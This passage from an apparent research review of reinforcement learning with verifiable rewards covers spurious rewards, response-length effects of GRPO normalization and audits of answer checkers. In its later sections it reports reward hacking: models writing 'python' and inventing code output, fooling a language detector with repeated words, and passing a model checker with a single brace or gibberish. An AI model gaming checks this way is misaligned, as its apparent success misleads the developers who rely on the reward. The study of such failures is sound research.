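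Shao and colleagues linked Qwen2.5-7B's gains to a switch from Python to prose. In Wu and colleagues' runs, however, the format reward raised the model's MATH-500 score by 14.5 points while its use of Python rose from 89.1% to 96.7%. The format gain must therefore have come from something else, perhaps from more solutions reaching a readable answer.

The boundary between strong and weak is not sharp. Coin-toss rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by 8.7 points, even though Qwen counts as weak there. Qwen also counts as weak on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, where it started at 45.2%, well above its 27.2% on Operation.

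One result casts doubt on that 27.2%. The models never solved the single logic question that the algorithm had picked, so every reward was zero and the training had nothing to reinforce. Wu and colleagues report that Qwen's entropy and response length hardly changed over 300 steps, yet Qwen's Operation score rises by 42 points in the table. If that score comes from the run they describe, the gain can't be due to learning, and the starting score was probably too low because of how they tested the untrained model. This weakens their case that false rewards work without leaked questions, which rests mainly on Operation.

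### Whether correct rewards add ability

If false rewards mainly bring out solutions that a model can already produce, correct rewards might do the same more efficiently. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Models trained with RLVR do better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models overtake them given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues infer that the base model already contains all the correct reasoning paths, and that training makes some of them more likely and others less likely.

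The weakness of this argument is that a right answer may be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a response as correct only if both its answer and its chain of thought, the written reasoning, are right.

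One comparison tested Qwen2.5-32B against the version trained by the *DAPO* recipe, with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judging each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k as the number of attempts grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the stronger evidence because it is newer than the base model.

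The advantage was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC, where the base model also soon found sound solutions. Training brought no improvement on Minerva Math. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because *DAPO* trains only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics problems and answers in freer forms. If they are right, choosing training problems to suit the answer checker limited what the training could improve.

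They also offer a theorem about why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning earns the reward, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group, with $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages approach

$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

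If a fraction $p = 0.2$ of responses use sound reasoning, and sound and flawed reasoning reach the right answer with probabilities $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, sound reasoning gets an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed reasoning −0.36. The update favours sound reasoning as long as it is more likely to reach the right answer, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

This calculation applies to any feature that makes a reward more likely, not just sound reasoning, and Wen and colleagues use it to explain why responses grow longer. Among the false rewards, a coin toss makes $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$, so both advantages are zero. Under a format reward, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the chances that sound and flawed solutions end in a readable box. Sound solutions may have an edge at first, but once the model boxes nearly everything, the two chances are almost equal and the pressure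 toward sound reasoning disappears. This is consistent with the format-only runs that stalled after about 15 steps.

The theorem is compatible with Yue and colleagues' account, however, because both describe training as making sound solutions more common. If the model never produces sound reasoning for a question, the update has none to reinforce.

The CoT-Pass@K comparison is more direct evidence against them, but it depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and got similar results whether they required one favourable verdict, a majority or all of them. Still, they count reasoning as correct only if it is complete, so a base model that skips steps could lose credit for sound reasoning it didn't write out in full. Some of the measured gap may therefore arise because the trained model writes out more of its steps. The comparison also covers only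 one pair of models.

Their own replication of the *DAPO* recipe shows the limits of rewarding answers alone. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning, and the reward no longer distinguished them from responses with sound reasoning.

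Wen and colleagues made a stronger claim in the version published at ICLR 2026, whose abstract says that RLVR can extend the reasoning boundary in both mathematics and code. In September 2026, Mao and colleagues raised a different objection to the view that everything is already in the base model. They write that a limited number of samples doesn't reveal everything a model could learn to do, and that the results of Yue and colleagues don't rule out that correct rewards supply information about the task. Mao and colleagues' own runs support the second point. On the checkpoint from the end of OLMo-2's pretraining, the correctness reward led to an average score of 82.0%, compared with 6.8% for the coin-toss reward.

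Rewards for correct answers add something that format and random rewards do not. Whether this counts as new ability depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries on average, 1,024 samples will miss the solution about nine times out of ten, and a trained model that solves the problem regularly will seem to have learned a new ability.

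## Why answers grow longer during training

Correctness rewards often make a model write longer answers as well as solve more problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign of advanced reasoning, such as the model reflecting on its work. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues argued that some of the growth could come from the training algorithm instead.

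Responses can grow because extra reasoning helps the model reach right answers, because of how the algorithm averages over tokens, or because the format rule lets the model add filler without penalty. Length rises in all three cases, so a length curve alone can't identify the cause.

### When more tokens help

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) gives a good example of useful growth in length, from training a 7-billion-parameter model. The developers first limited responses to about 8,000 tokens. The model had to compress its reasoning, and its accuracy fell before recovering over 1,000 to 2,000 steps. They then doubled the limit. Within 500 steps, the average response grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. Length and accuracy then levelled off together, with responses still well below the new limit.

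Longer answers don't improve accuracy indefinitely. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy usually rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% when trained without a penalty, with answers averaging over 12,000 tokens. On the harder AIME 2025, the same model kept improving with length, from 13.3% to 21.5%.

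The longest answers weren't simply padding, because the model's most common answer to a question was right more often as length grew, even at lengths where the accuracy of single attempts had stopped rising. Individual attempts also varied more around that answer.

### How dividing by length favours long mistakes

GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. Leaving out clipping, the update for $G$ responses with advantages $A_i$ and lengths $L_i$ is

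$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla\log\pi(o_{i,t}),$$

where $\pi(o_{i,t})$ is the probability of token $t$ in response $i$. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, the penalty is 0.01 per token when the answer has 100 tokens and 0.001 per token when it has 1,000. The two answers are equally wrong, but training discourages the long one only a tenth as strongly. Long answers therefore make up a growing share of the wrong ones. For right answers the effect is reversed, and training favours short ones.

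Liu and colleagues removed this effect with Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of each response's own length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. The table compares GRPO and Dr. GRPO for a group with two right and two wrong answers, using a constant of 1,000.

| Response | GRPO, weight per token | Dr. GRPO, weight per token |
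|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.0005 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

Under Dr. GRPO, a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its response. The constant only sets the overall size of the update.

The model has no access to the reference answer, but its own text often contains signs that a solution is going badly, such as an unresolved contradiction. A wrong answer is then likely, and GRPO's division by length favours continuing over stopping. When a solution is going well, the division favours finishing quickly. If right and wrong answers to a question are equally long on average, these pressures roughly cancel, so the overall average length changes little while wrong answers grow longer and right ones shorter. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also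 describes the effect on GRPO training as modest, because the contributions of right and wrong answers generally balance.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B with the R1 template and MATH training questions. Responses lengthened under both algorithms while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward gains had slowed, but Dr. GRPO prevented this. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy was about the same. A Llama model with extra mathematics pretraining showed a similar difference in length. Dr. GRPO makes two changes to GRPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, though the calculation suggests that this division is the main cause of the extra length.

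PPO implementations can have the same problem as GRPO. The PPO formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they examined did, including the code for *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. Growth in response length in those projects is therefore also ambiguous evidence of deeper reasoning.

Later measurements agree on the direction of the effect but not its size. Nohara and colleagues found that wrong answers became much longer than right ones when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO's averaging. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 grade-school problems averaged 281 tokens before training and 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, while right answers stayed at 212. Even that small rise might not mean that answers to the same questions got longer, because a trained model gets different questions wrong. If it has learned to solve the easier ones,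 its remaining mistakes are on harder questions, which tend to need longer answers.

Removing the division by response length does not reliably improve accuracy. *VL Norm* (2025) compared the averaging rules on mathematics and a number puzzle, using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The average score was 68.0% with GRPO's rule and 66.2% with Dr. GRPO's. Dr. GRPO's main benefit seems to be shorter incorrect answers.

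### Length inertia in Ring-Zero

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) describes a reinforcement learning run on a base model with a trillion parameters. The team tested individual design choices on a smaller model with 104 billion parameters. Responses grew considerably longer when they summed the loss over all tokens without dividing by length, but stayed about the same length when they divided each response's loss by its length.

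The version that made responses grow treats length the same way as Dr. GRPO, which seems to contradict what Liu and colleagues found. Tang and colleagues explain that a loss summed over tokens gives more credit to longer responses. But such a loss also penalizes wrong responses more when they are long.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, express both halves in one formula. If right answers average $\bar T_+$ tokens and wrong answers $\bar T_-$, an average over all tokens gives

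$$\text{objective} \propto \bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+ - \bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-,$$

where $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the average per-token terms for right and wrong answers. If wrong answers average 900 tokens and right ones 600, the wrong answers carry 1.5 times the weight. Dividing by length removes this difference by shrinking the influence of long responses, whether they are right or wrong.

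The two results are therefore compatible. Dividing by length weakens the pressure to shorten answers if long ones are mostly wrong, and the pressure to lengthen them if long ones are more often right. The first case may well apply to a small model that rambles, and the second is plausible for Ring-Zero, whose base model began with short responses to problems that need long derivations.

The best averaging rule probably depends on the model, and the differences in accuracy are small. Across two models and two training sets, Huang and colleagues found that averaging over all tokens, rather than within each response first, changed peak accuracy by between −0.7 and +1.3 points. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to suspect the averaging rule if responses gradually get longer while accuracy stays flat. That is sensible, but the guide recommends averaging within each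 response, the rule Dr. GRPO was designed to replace. Developers would do better to compare the lengths of right and wrong answers before choosing a rule.

Tang and colleagues use the term "length inertia" for growth in response length that continues whether or not a problem needs it. They found that responses kept getting longer even on easy questions that the model already answered correctly on the first attempt. Questions that the model always solves produce no update, so this growth must carry over from training on other questions. In another test, doubling the response limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but barely raised the reward.

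To remedy this, they sampled several of the model's responses to each question, kept the shortest correct one and had the model remove redundant parts. They then fine-tuned the original base model on the shortened solutions and resumed reinforcement learning, this time dividing each response's loss by its length. The trillion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% after the first round of reinforcement learning to 88.1% after fine-tuning and 92.5% after the second round. Shorter training texts, a fresh start from the base model and more training could each have contributed to these gains, but the shortening didn't prevent the model from improving.

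On AIME problems that Ring-Zero and four other models all solved, Ring-Zero's solutions averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as any of the others used.

### A format rule with no stopping point

A loose format rule can produce filler under any averaging rule. In Ring-Zero, a response earned one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. Tang and colleagues compared two versions of the format rule on the 104-billion-parameter model.

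| | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Required tags | Around the thinking | Around the thinking and around the answer |
| Required ending | None | The response must stop after the final tag |
| Result | Length rose rapidly while reward stood still | Responses stopped properly |

Under the looser rule, the model gave its answer and then kept adding garbled text without stopping. The rule neither required nor penalized this text. When a response with a long stretch of it received a high reward, the update reinforced the garbled text along with the solution.

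The stricter rule makes the end-of-response marker, a special token that stops generation, part of the required format, so responses that don't stop get no credit. Tang and colleagues used this rule in every stage of training.

A rule against trailing text can also harm training. Lu and colleagues found that their 70-character limit led to an early collapse. The models and templates differed too much to identify the reason. One possible reason is that a closing answer tag gives the model a clear place to stop, whereas a box often appears in a sentence the model still has to finish.

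### A length limit is also a format rule

A response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer receives no reward, so the limit acts as a hidden format reward for answering in time. Filler adds to the risk of being cut off this way only if it comes before the answer.

Suppose that all eight responses to a question reason correctly, but the length limit cuts off three of them. The five finished responses each get a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.77, while the other three each get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1.29. Because none of the responses contains a reasoning error, the update only trains the model to be brief.

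*PAEC* (2026) acknowledges this pressure in its own experiments, which capped responses at 3,072 tokens. The limit cut off about a tenth of responses at the start of training and fewer as the model adapted. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) concludes that a low limit may shorten responses by itself. Many methods for shortening reasoning add a length penalty but also train with a much lower limit than the original model had, such as 4,000 tokens instead of 16,000 to 24,000. To measure the penalty's effect, developers need a comparison run with the same limit and no penalty.

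A very low length limit can stop learning. If it cuts off every response in a group before the answer, the group provides no signal, which *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) calls reward starvation. The paper's solution is to put several problems in one prompt and reward the share the model solves. Even if the limit cuts off every response, some will have solved more problems than others.

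In *DAPO*, masking cut-off responses (leaving them out of the update) raised the AIME 2024 score by six points. A gradual length penalty, added later in the same series of experiments, raised the score from 38% to 41%.

Later results are less favourable to masking. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence from *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) that masking helps at short length limits but not at long ones. In *VL Norm*'s tests on the number puzzle, masking produced the longest responses and a gradual penalty the shortest, and neither was effective. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a paper on coding models, reports that masking more of the cut-off responses made length grow faster and settle closer to the limit. Training was most stable when the developers masked only some of the cut-off responses and excluded those that were repetitive or wrong.

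Why would masking make responses longer? Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, give a mathematical explanation for PPO, whose critic predicts the reward. If unfinished responses earn nothing, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(\text{finished}) \times \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{finished}].$$

When developers mask cut-off responses for both the model and the critic, training improves only the accuracy of the responses that finish. A model that finishes 90% of its responses and gets half of those right scores 45% overall. Another that finishes 10% and gets 80% of those right scores 8% overall, but it scores higher on the masked objective.

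Zhou and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. With cut-off responses masked for both the model and the critic, the average reward of finished responses rose while the share of cut-off responses approached 100%. Without masking, the reward collapsed repeatedly. The best method masked cut-off responses only for the model, although the reward still dropped sharply near step 160.

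GRPO uses the group's average reward in place of a critic, so it should matter whether masked responses still count toward that average. For example, a group might have two right answers, two wrong answers and four masked responses that were cut off. If the cut-off responses count as zeros, the average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong answer is 0.25 below it. The net push on the finished responses is upward, which favours finishing. If the average covers only the finished responses, it is 0.5, and the upward and downward pushes cancel.

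Discarding long responses can pose a similar danger. Nohara and colleagues tried to replicate a published method that trains only on the shortest responses, in their case 8 of every 16, but average length rose above that of a run with no length control. They suspect that the filter removed long wrong answers, so the model was never penalized for them.

The hidden format reward also depends on how the grader treats unfinished text. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), language models graded the answers of models trained on legal and financial questions, and responses grew toward the 5,000-token limit. By the end of training, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of responses. A language model can give credit for the text before the cutoff, which may be why the limit did little to restrain length.

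### Telling useful length from filler

If a model writes twice as much after training, developers can check whether it solves more problems than before within the same token limit, and how many more it solves with each increase in that limit. Part of this comparison is easy with Ring-Zero, because in its final stage Tang and colleagues trained the model to work in three modes with different limits.

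| Mode | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

Moving from low to medium adds about 5,700 tokens and 22 points on AIME. Moving from medium to high adds another 12,700 tokens but only 0.6 points, about a fifth of a problem. On HMMT, a harder student competition, moving from medium to high adds 4.3 points, so extra tokens that barely help on one test can still be useful on another.

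The length of wrong answers is a more direct test of the averaging rule. The test should include only questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training, because otherwise a change in which questions it fails can look like a change in length. Groups in which every response is right are also informative. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) treats unusually long responses in these groups as redundant, because the model already solves the question reliably, and cuts them short during training.

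Text after the final answer is the easiest kind of filler to detect, because developers can count the tokens between the closing answer tag, or the last boxed answer, and the end of the response. It can't help the model reach an answer it has already given, but it can make the model lose credit, as happened with the OLMo-2 checkpoints that invented another question after answering.

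## Audits of answer checkers and experiments with planted errors

An answer checker can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive), and not only by misreading text that follows the answer. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the checker accepts, so these errors can affect how a model writes as well as how fast it learns. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of such errors, and the audits they cite show how common the errors are.

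### How often checkers reject right answers

If the reference answer is 1/2 and the model boxes 0.5, a checker that computes both values gives 1, but one that compares only characters gives 0.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often checkers reject correct answers, without having anyone judge the answers. A program rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that keep their mathematical meaning, so any rejection of a rewrite was a mistake. The audit covered four checkers, two of which were different settings of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library.

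| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison after tidying, from the DeepSeekMath code | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Three stages: characters, numerical value, algebra | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

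Most of the failures have little to do with mathematics. Both Math-Verify settings rejected $\frac{1}{2}$ when a full stop followed it. Replacing a fraction with a decimal caused fewer problems, though the string comparison still rejected 25.4% of those rewrites. The three-stage checker never rejected a rewrite it could parse, but it returned no verdict on the other 12.7%.

The audit scored each checker only on the forms it is meant to handle, so the number of rewrites per checker ranges from 22,953 to 31,266, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. Some of the 41-point spread may therefore come from differences in the mix of rewrites. The two Math-Verify settings gave different results on 49.9% of rewrites, but that comparison includes LaTeX forms that the plain setting isn't meant to handle.

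The three-stage checker also accepted some wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every one when the correct answer was smaller. AIME answers stop at 999, so a developer who tested the checker only on AIME would never see this error.

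Models don't produce these rewrites equally often, so the audit doesn't measure how many real answers a checker misjudges. For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and collected the 226,000 boxed answers that a common rule-based checker rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were right. Xu and colleagues read 200 of these 87,000 and disagreed with the models about one.

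This figure is a share of rejected responses, not of all responses as the abstract of *TinyV* states. The model wrote about a million responses, so the 87,000 wrongly rejected ones are probably around a tenth of its right answers. The most common cause of these errors was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that can't match "one hundred" to "100".

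An estimate that checkers reject one in ten right answers is close to what *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found for three rule-based checkers. The answers they accepted were right more than 99% of the time, but they accepted only 86% of right answers on average and 78% on the hardest dataset. They rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. Extracting the answer from a response can also introduce errors. In *Tulu 3*, extraction alone moved MATH scores by up to 10 points.

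These errors affect training. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on difficult questions, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts on average. Early in training, it marked every answer wrong for 50% of the questions, whereas the language models did so for only 35%. The checker therefore rejected every right answer the model produced for about 15% of questions, and those questions gave GRPO no learning signal.

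### Random errors and the factor J

The damage depends on whether the checker's errors are random or systematic. Random errors are like chance flips of the verdict, with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is right. Systematic errors depend on another feature of the response, such as a full stop or a particular word, which the model can learn to produce or avoid.

For random errors, one number summarises how much of the signal remains:

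$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}.$$

Suppose that a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones. Right answers then get an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.1, a difference of $J = 0.6$ instead of the 1 a perfect checker would give. If half the answers are right, the average reward is 0.4, and right answers score 0.3 above it on average, compared with 0.5 under a perfect checker. Even after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the signal is only about 61% of its full strength.

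Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what this means for training. If $p$ is the share of wrong answers, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, then on average

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

When $J$ is positive, wrong answers become rarer, and more noise only slows this. When $J$ is zero, the rewards give the model no learning signal, and when $J$ is negative, wrong answers increase until they dominate. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the rewards of Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming tasks. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

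The prediction that noise affects only the speed of learning holds up less well. Gupta and Joshi report that at $J = 0.3$, models in these experiments scored 16.0 when the errors were mainly false negatives and 14.6 when they were mainly false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. They also cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B tolerated flipped rewards on 40% of questions, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4.

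*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that the accuracy gap persisted when two small Qwen2.5 models generated many more rollouts per question. But Rad and colleagues' prediction is about training for more steps, not generating more rollouts per question.

### Planting errors in a perfect checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors by starting with a perfect checker and adding one error at a time. The task was to add and subtract long decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they always knew the right answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with the *DAPO* algorithm, using four rollouts for each of 64 questions, and tested them on 500 new questions.

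| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects any response with a LaTeX display formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects any response without one | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
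| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic rejections mostly delayed learning, though some left OLMo well below its best score. Systematic acceptances did much more harm. The "python" model fell from 20.6% to 0.6% during training, whereas the same model with a perfect checker reached 85.6%.

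Both words earned full reward. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then usually did the arithmetic correctly, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. For the sum above, one response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Shao and colleagues' reward for "python" had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on competition problems, so the effect depends on whether the rewarded habit suits the model and task.

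The runs that levelled off resemble training on a format reward alone. The checker that accepted nearly correct answers was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, which left little signal to improve the arithmetic. These runs' gains also look smaller against a better baseline, because the untrained Qwen model scored 53.3% when Egashira and colleagues lowered its sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6.

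The factor $J$ can't predict the collapse. The "python" checker never rejects a right answer, so its false negative rate is zero and $J$ can't fall below zero, however many wrong answers it accepts. Under Rad and colleagues' formula, the model should at worst stop improving. The formula assumes all wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward, but here only those with "python" earn one, and they always do. As the model shifts toward those answers, the false positive rate rises.

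A checker's low error rate before training offers little protection. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of nearly correct answers that the checker accepted, so that the wrong answers it accepted were either all too high or all too low. The new checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but both models ended up worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided reward probably taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

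The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. It did not fully hold for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" during training and so learned almost as if the checker were perfect.

### Which triggers a model learns

Egashira and colleagues explain these differences by how often the trigger appears before training and whether responses that contain it tend to be right. They measure the second property as conditional advantage:

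$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*,$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses containing trigger $t$ and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would give response $i$. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are right more often than average.

To test the idea, researchers collected three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses and trained about 60 models, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Four of the models show the pattern.

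| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase in correct sums |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase in correct sums |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To solve the problem without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt without answering |

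A harmful trigger caused damage only when it was common enough at the start. Egashira and colleagues say that rare harmful triggers fade because the true reward doesn't reinforce them. This explanation is incomplete, because a response with the trigger always earns full reward, whether or not its answer is right. A more complete explanation is that the model can also earn reward by doing the arithmetic correctly. As it gets better at the task, the trigger adds less reward, so a rare trigger may not spread in time.

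The competition also explains the results when the trigger worked only some of the time. If "python" is rewarded with probability $f$ and responses containing it are almost never right, their average reward is about $f$. Doing the arithmetic earns a higher average reward once the model's accuracy exceeds $f$.

| How often "python" earned a reward | Accuracy at which honesty pays better | Result |
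|---|---|---|
| 100% | Never | Collapse |
| 80% | Above about 80% | Long delay; Qwen declined at first, then recovered after about step 100 |
| 50% | Above about 50% | Close to training with a perfect checker |

Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage. But conditional advantage depends only on which answers are truly correct, so it is the same whether the trigger works every time or half the time.

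Some triggers are hard for models to produce at will. When the checker accepted any response within a certain range of lengths, the models usually exploited this flaw only a little, and it only delayed learning. They exploited it most when the accepted lengths were around 300 tokens, the length responses also reached under a perfect checker.

Naturally occurring errors may be hard to exploit in the same way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming exercises whose published tests let some faulty programs pass. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems barely changed and the false positives did not grow over 800 steps. Experiments with planted words show what can happen when an error is easy to trigger, but they don't measure how many real checkers have such an error.

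### Changing the answer to suit the checker

Models also adapt to false negatives. In their most extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every response that a language detector classified as English, even if the answer was right. At first, this rule rejected nearly all right answers. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but inserted repeated words that caused the detector to misclassify the text. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but after a longer delay than under the other rejection rules. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the change of language.

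When a checker wrongly rejects correct answers, a model can learn to avoid those rejections only if the checker accepts some of its other answers. If the checker rejects every answer in a subject, the model gets no reward there to learn from.

Other adaptations are milder. Gupta and Joshi cite models that learned to append a box to their responses to pass Math-Verify. This adds a few tokens and makes the answer easier to find. The table above shows that avoiding a LaTeX formula also had little effect on either model's score, but having to include one lowered OLMo's score by nearly nine points.

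However, format-dependent rejections can substantially harm a model's performance. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which a model trained with such rejections scored 20.4, compared with 31.2 when the training algorithm corrected for them. In the same study, training on uncorrected noisy rewards lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge from 73.9 to 43.9, so the harm can extend beyond the training task.

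Multiple-choice questions avoid most parsing problems because the answer is a single letter, but a model can guess the letter or rule out poor options. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same questions with different numbers of options. On ten-option tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 58.6% after training with ten options and 52.4% after training with two.

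Models generally did best when training and test questions had the same number of options, even if that number was small, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. Guo and colleagues suggest that the models overfit to the number of options. The quality of the wrong options also mattered. With two options per question, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 47.0% after training with the most tempting wrong option and 39.9% after training with the least tempting one.

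### What the remedies gain

Rule-based checkers are nearly always right when they accept an answer, so one remedy is to have a model recheck only the answers they reject. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to do this. Huang and colleagues combined Math-Verify with a reasoning model of the same size that had not been trained for the task.

| Remedy | Model trained | Average score without it | Average score with it | Extra training time |
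|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyV | Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8 | 54.5 | 6% |
| TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2 | 60.0 | 6% |
| Untrained second checker | Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 57.3 | 25.7% |

Each remedy adds two to three points. However, TinyV's gain for Qwen2.5-7B comes almost entirely from one test, HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to check. The model's score on that test rose by 10 points, while its average on the other three rose by only 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by an average of 1.6 points on the other tests, mainly because it solved four more AMC problems.

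The training questions also favoured TinyV, because Xu and colleagues chose ones where the old checker had rejected correct answers. But the old checker graded the three standard tests, so it may have rejected some of the correct answers that TinyV had taught the model to give. Huang and colleagues' gain is spread over six tests, although they report each run's best checkpoint, which may inflate both scores.

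A more accurate second checker can be worse for training. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs, it recognized 62% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had missed, up from 49%. But after about 450 steps of training with this checker, the reward rose sharply while true accuracy fell, because the model being trained had learned to pass with a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish. The run's best score was 55.6, only 0.6 above the score with Math-Verify alone.

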